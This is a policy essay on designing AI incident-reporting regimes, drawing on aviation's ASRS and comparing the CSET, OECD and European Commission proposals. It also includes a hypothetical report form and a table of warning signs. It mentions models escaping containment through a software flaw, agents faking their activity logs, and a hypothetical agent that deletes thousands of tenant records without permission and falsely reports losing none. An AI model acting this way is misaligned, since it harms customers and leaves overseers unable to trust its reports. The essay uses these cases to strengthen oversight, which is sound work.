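The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for protected reporting. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time can describe it to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the details that identify the pilot and looks for hazards that other crews might meet. The FAA generally can't use the report to punish the pilot, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and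 Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source revealed.

An AI version of aviation's voluntary reporting system would let an engineer describe a model's near escape to an agency that can't fine the engineer's employer. It should supplement the developer's compulsory report, because aviation's system mainly protects individuals, and airlines still have to report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. It also couldn't measure risk, because people choose whether to file, and an increase in reports could come from more hazards or more trust in the system.

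The system is hard to copy. The National Academies describe related schemes for railroads, firefighters and New York City's transit system. The federal railroad scheme also uses NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and already share little about their models. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist at AI companies. Close cooperation could also make a regulator too friendly with the companies it oversees.

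Anonymity would also be weaker. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them would know about a particular escape. Removing enough detail to protect the engineer who reported it could leave almost nothing to learn from.

### Secrecy and publication

California keeps incident reports secret, so the public won't learn which models pose a threat, as CalMatters noted before the law took effect. This secrecy is the most disputed choice in the design, and both sides have good arguments.

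People who fear lawsuits or punishment report less. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected those reports from discovery in court. Some firms keep fewer records when they expect opponents to read them later. OpenAI's experience won't reassure its competitors. The company published an account of the Hugging Face attack in July. Huo reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

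Publishing incident reports can also help attackers. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a full description could have helped criminals use it against other companies before those companies had fixed it. Reports may reveal trade secrets too, such as what an unreleased model can do.

But most of the evidence on candor is about individuals. Unlike a nurse who may risk her job by reporting her own mistake, a frontier developer has lawyers and a legal duty to report, and sometimes its victim already knows what happened. Wei and Heim found little research on how confidentiality affects mandatory reporting by companies. The Belfer Center found that companies usually disclose no more about cyberattacks than the law requires, and that when they do say more, they leave out what makes them look bad. Confidentiality might make companies more candid with officials,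 but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Utah removed a heart drug from its prescription trial after members of two state boards criticized the published list, and a video exposed Waymo's problem with school buses. Publication also lets developers learn from each other's incidents. If one company's agent forges its activity log, every other company should check whether its agents do the same. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of its use were unclear. A private agreement between developers also does little to inform the hospitals and banks that use their models.

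The state doesn't have to treat a whole report the same way. It could publish some parts quickly and hold others back:

| Part of the report | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company, model, date, type of event, severity and rate | Within 30 days | Lets outsiders compare the report with other evidence |
| Description of events and causes | After 90 days, with redactions that the state approves | Lets other developers learn |
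| Technical details of an attack | After a fix, or after one year at the latest | Gives companies time to protect themselves |
| Logs and customer data | Never, but auditors can read them | Protects privacy and trade secrets |
| Voluntary reports from employees | As summaries without names | Protects the people who file |

The federal crash database already works a little like this, since NHTSA publishes the basic facts and lets companies ask it to withhold the narrative. Cruise's incomplete crash reports are a good reason for the state to control the redactions. The one-year limit is necessary because some AI faults can't be fully fixed. A software company can patch a security hole, but a model's bad behavior is often probabilistic, and retraining may only make it rarer.

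Naming companies will make them somewhat less candid, and I expect the effect to be largest for near misses that nobody outside the company has seen. The state could leave the company's name out of those reports, at least at first. When an incident harms an outsider, the victim can usually go public anyway, so withholding the name does more to shield the developer than to encourage reporting.

### How the published proposals differ

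The leading proposals disagree about who should report and how much a first report should contain. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In a 2025 follow-up, CSET specified what a mandatory report should contain and called for an independent agency to find facts that aren't obvious when a company files its report.

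Perset and colleagues built the OECD's common framework from 29 of the 88 criteria they found in four existing sources. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. The framework suits an international database that accepts reports from anyone, because a bystander may know little beyond what happened. But it requires too little from a developer, who can leave out the name and version of the system, the company behind it and the date of the event.

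| Proposal | Who would report | Near misses | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues | Anyone | Included as hazards | Categories from the start |
| CSET | Companies, with voluntary and citizen channels | Included | Categories from the start |
| European Commission templates | Companies | Left out | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Anyone | Left as an open question | Suspected factors first, details later |

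The Commission has the better approach to causes, because a developer that must choose a category on the second day will often guess. Its templates are weaker on victims. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission focuses narrowly on harm to users, while the OECD covers many other groups. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by agents it wasn't using. The most useful small idea comes from Sidhu and colleagues' own form, which marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The form counts the people affected but doesn't record how much the system was used.

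Other proposals address what happens before or after the report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system, and draws on rules for nuclear power, dangerous biological research and aviation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* discusses when a government should involve other countries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that governments support independent databases that can check companies' reports.

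### Where the lessons stop

A plane has one main safety regulator, but a frontier model that drafts leases, writes software and advises patients may fall under several. A medical board, a bank supervisor and a housing agency might each receive one odd report and never learn that the same fault caused all three. Some financial rules require firms to group their incidents to find common causes, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no equivalent in the AI rules it studied. A shared identification number for each model version would at least make such grouping possible.

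Many AI harms are harder to see than a crash. An agent might write a security flaw into a program, and criminals might not exploit the flaw until two years later. By then, the model's developer may have no record of the agent's work, particularly if the customer had asked it not to store their data. If the developer released the model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer may never receive any logs.

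Pilots usually want to explain a near miss because they could die in the next one, but an AI agent may give a false account of what it did. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of their activity logs. Investigators therefore need records that the agent can't edit.

The worst events are too rare for officials to estimate their likelihood from incident counts. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 a year, or one catastrophe every 3.3 years. That limit also assumes a constant risk, but developers replace their models every few months. Near misses can help, but nobody has evidence of which ones tend to precede an AI catastrophe, as aviation has from its accidents. Officials will therefore have to rely partly on tests and on judgment about how a small failure could become a large one.

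### A model form for one event

In a hypothetical incident, a property manager asks an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in a tenant database. The agent deletes thousands of genuine records and tells the manager that it lost nothing. Two days later, the manager can't find a tenant's account and calls the developer. Wei and Heim mention a real case from 2025 in which an AI system deleted a company's code.

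| Field | Fast notice, March 6 | Full report, April 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial, number 27-014 | Final, number 27-014 |
| System | Business agent, version 3.1 | Same; version 3.0 has the same fault |
| Event began | March 3 (known) | March 3, 9:42 a.m. (known) |
| Detected | March 5, by the customer (known) | Same; the developer's monitors raised no alert |
| What the agent did | Deleted records without permission; number unknown | Deleted 4,180 of 61,000 records |
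| What the agent told the customer | That it had lost no records | That it had merged 610 duplicates and lost no records |
| Permissions | Could delete without confirmation (known) | Same; this was the default setting |
| Harm | One business; effect on tenants unknown | 3,900 records restored and 280 lost; 12 tenants received wrong bills; no injuries |
| Actual severity (OECD scale) | Incident (estimated) | Incident |
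| Worst plausible severity | Serious incident (estimated) | Serious incident, because 14 clinics used the same setting |
| Cause | Unknown | Agent treated relatives at one address as duplicates and wrote its summary from its plan instead of the deletion log; reason for not checking the log unknown |
| Similar cases | Unknown; search under way | Nine, including this one |
| Denominator | Not yet available | 212,000 tasks with permission to delete, in the 90 days to March 5 |
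| Search method | Not yet available | Software flagged 340 tasks, and staff read them all and found the nine; a random 1,500 of the other tasks contained none |
| Action taken | Deletions now need the customer's confirmation | Summaries now come from the log; developer has told the other eight customers |
| Evidence | Logs preserved | Logs available to the auditor |

The fast notice is useful even though it leaves much unknown, because officials learn from it that the agent could delete data without asking and that the developer has changed this. The form records the agent's false statement separately because a developer could otherwise describe the deletion accurately and leave out the deception.

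The search found nine cases in 212,000 tasks, or about four per 100,000. By the rule of three, it could have missed similar cases in up to 0.2% of the unflagged tasks, or about 420 tasks. If an incident report gave only the count of nine and not the search method, a regulator might close the file instead of asking for a larger sample.

SB 53 wouldn't require either report. The agent injured nobody, and it deceived a customer instead of its developer.

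### Signs that a regime is failing

Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, so each should prompt a specific check:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | Nothing reportable happened | Lawsuits, news and the log of rejected events |
| Identical wording in several reports | One fault caused them all | Whether the logs show the same sequence of events |
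| News arrives before the filing | The developer learned from the news too | When its staff first discussed the event |
| One or two companies file everything | They run more tasks or look harder | Filing rates and monitoring at the others |
| Outsiders detect nearly every event | Only victims could see the harm | Whether the developer's monitors catch planted failures |
| Almost every event falls just below the severity threshold | Serious events really are rare | A sample that independent reviewers grade again |
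| Notices never lead to final reports | Investigations are still running | The age of each open case |
| The same cause keeps returning | The fault is hard to fix | What the developer changed after the first report |

In July 2026, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Other companies may have had none, missed them, or not disclosed them. The public can't tell which, and still couldn't if companies reported incidents confidentially.

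*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident regimes partly by whether governments have published records of specific incidents they received or handled. A government can have a reporting channel and a legal duty and still fail this test, as California apparently did in early December 2026.

A rising number of reports in the first few years is often a good sign, because companies are learning what to look for and starting to trust the scheme. Before the scheme opens, the agency should estimate how many reports each developer will file, using the number of tasks and the failures found in testing. If a developer then reports no incidents, the agency can compare that count with its estimate.
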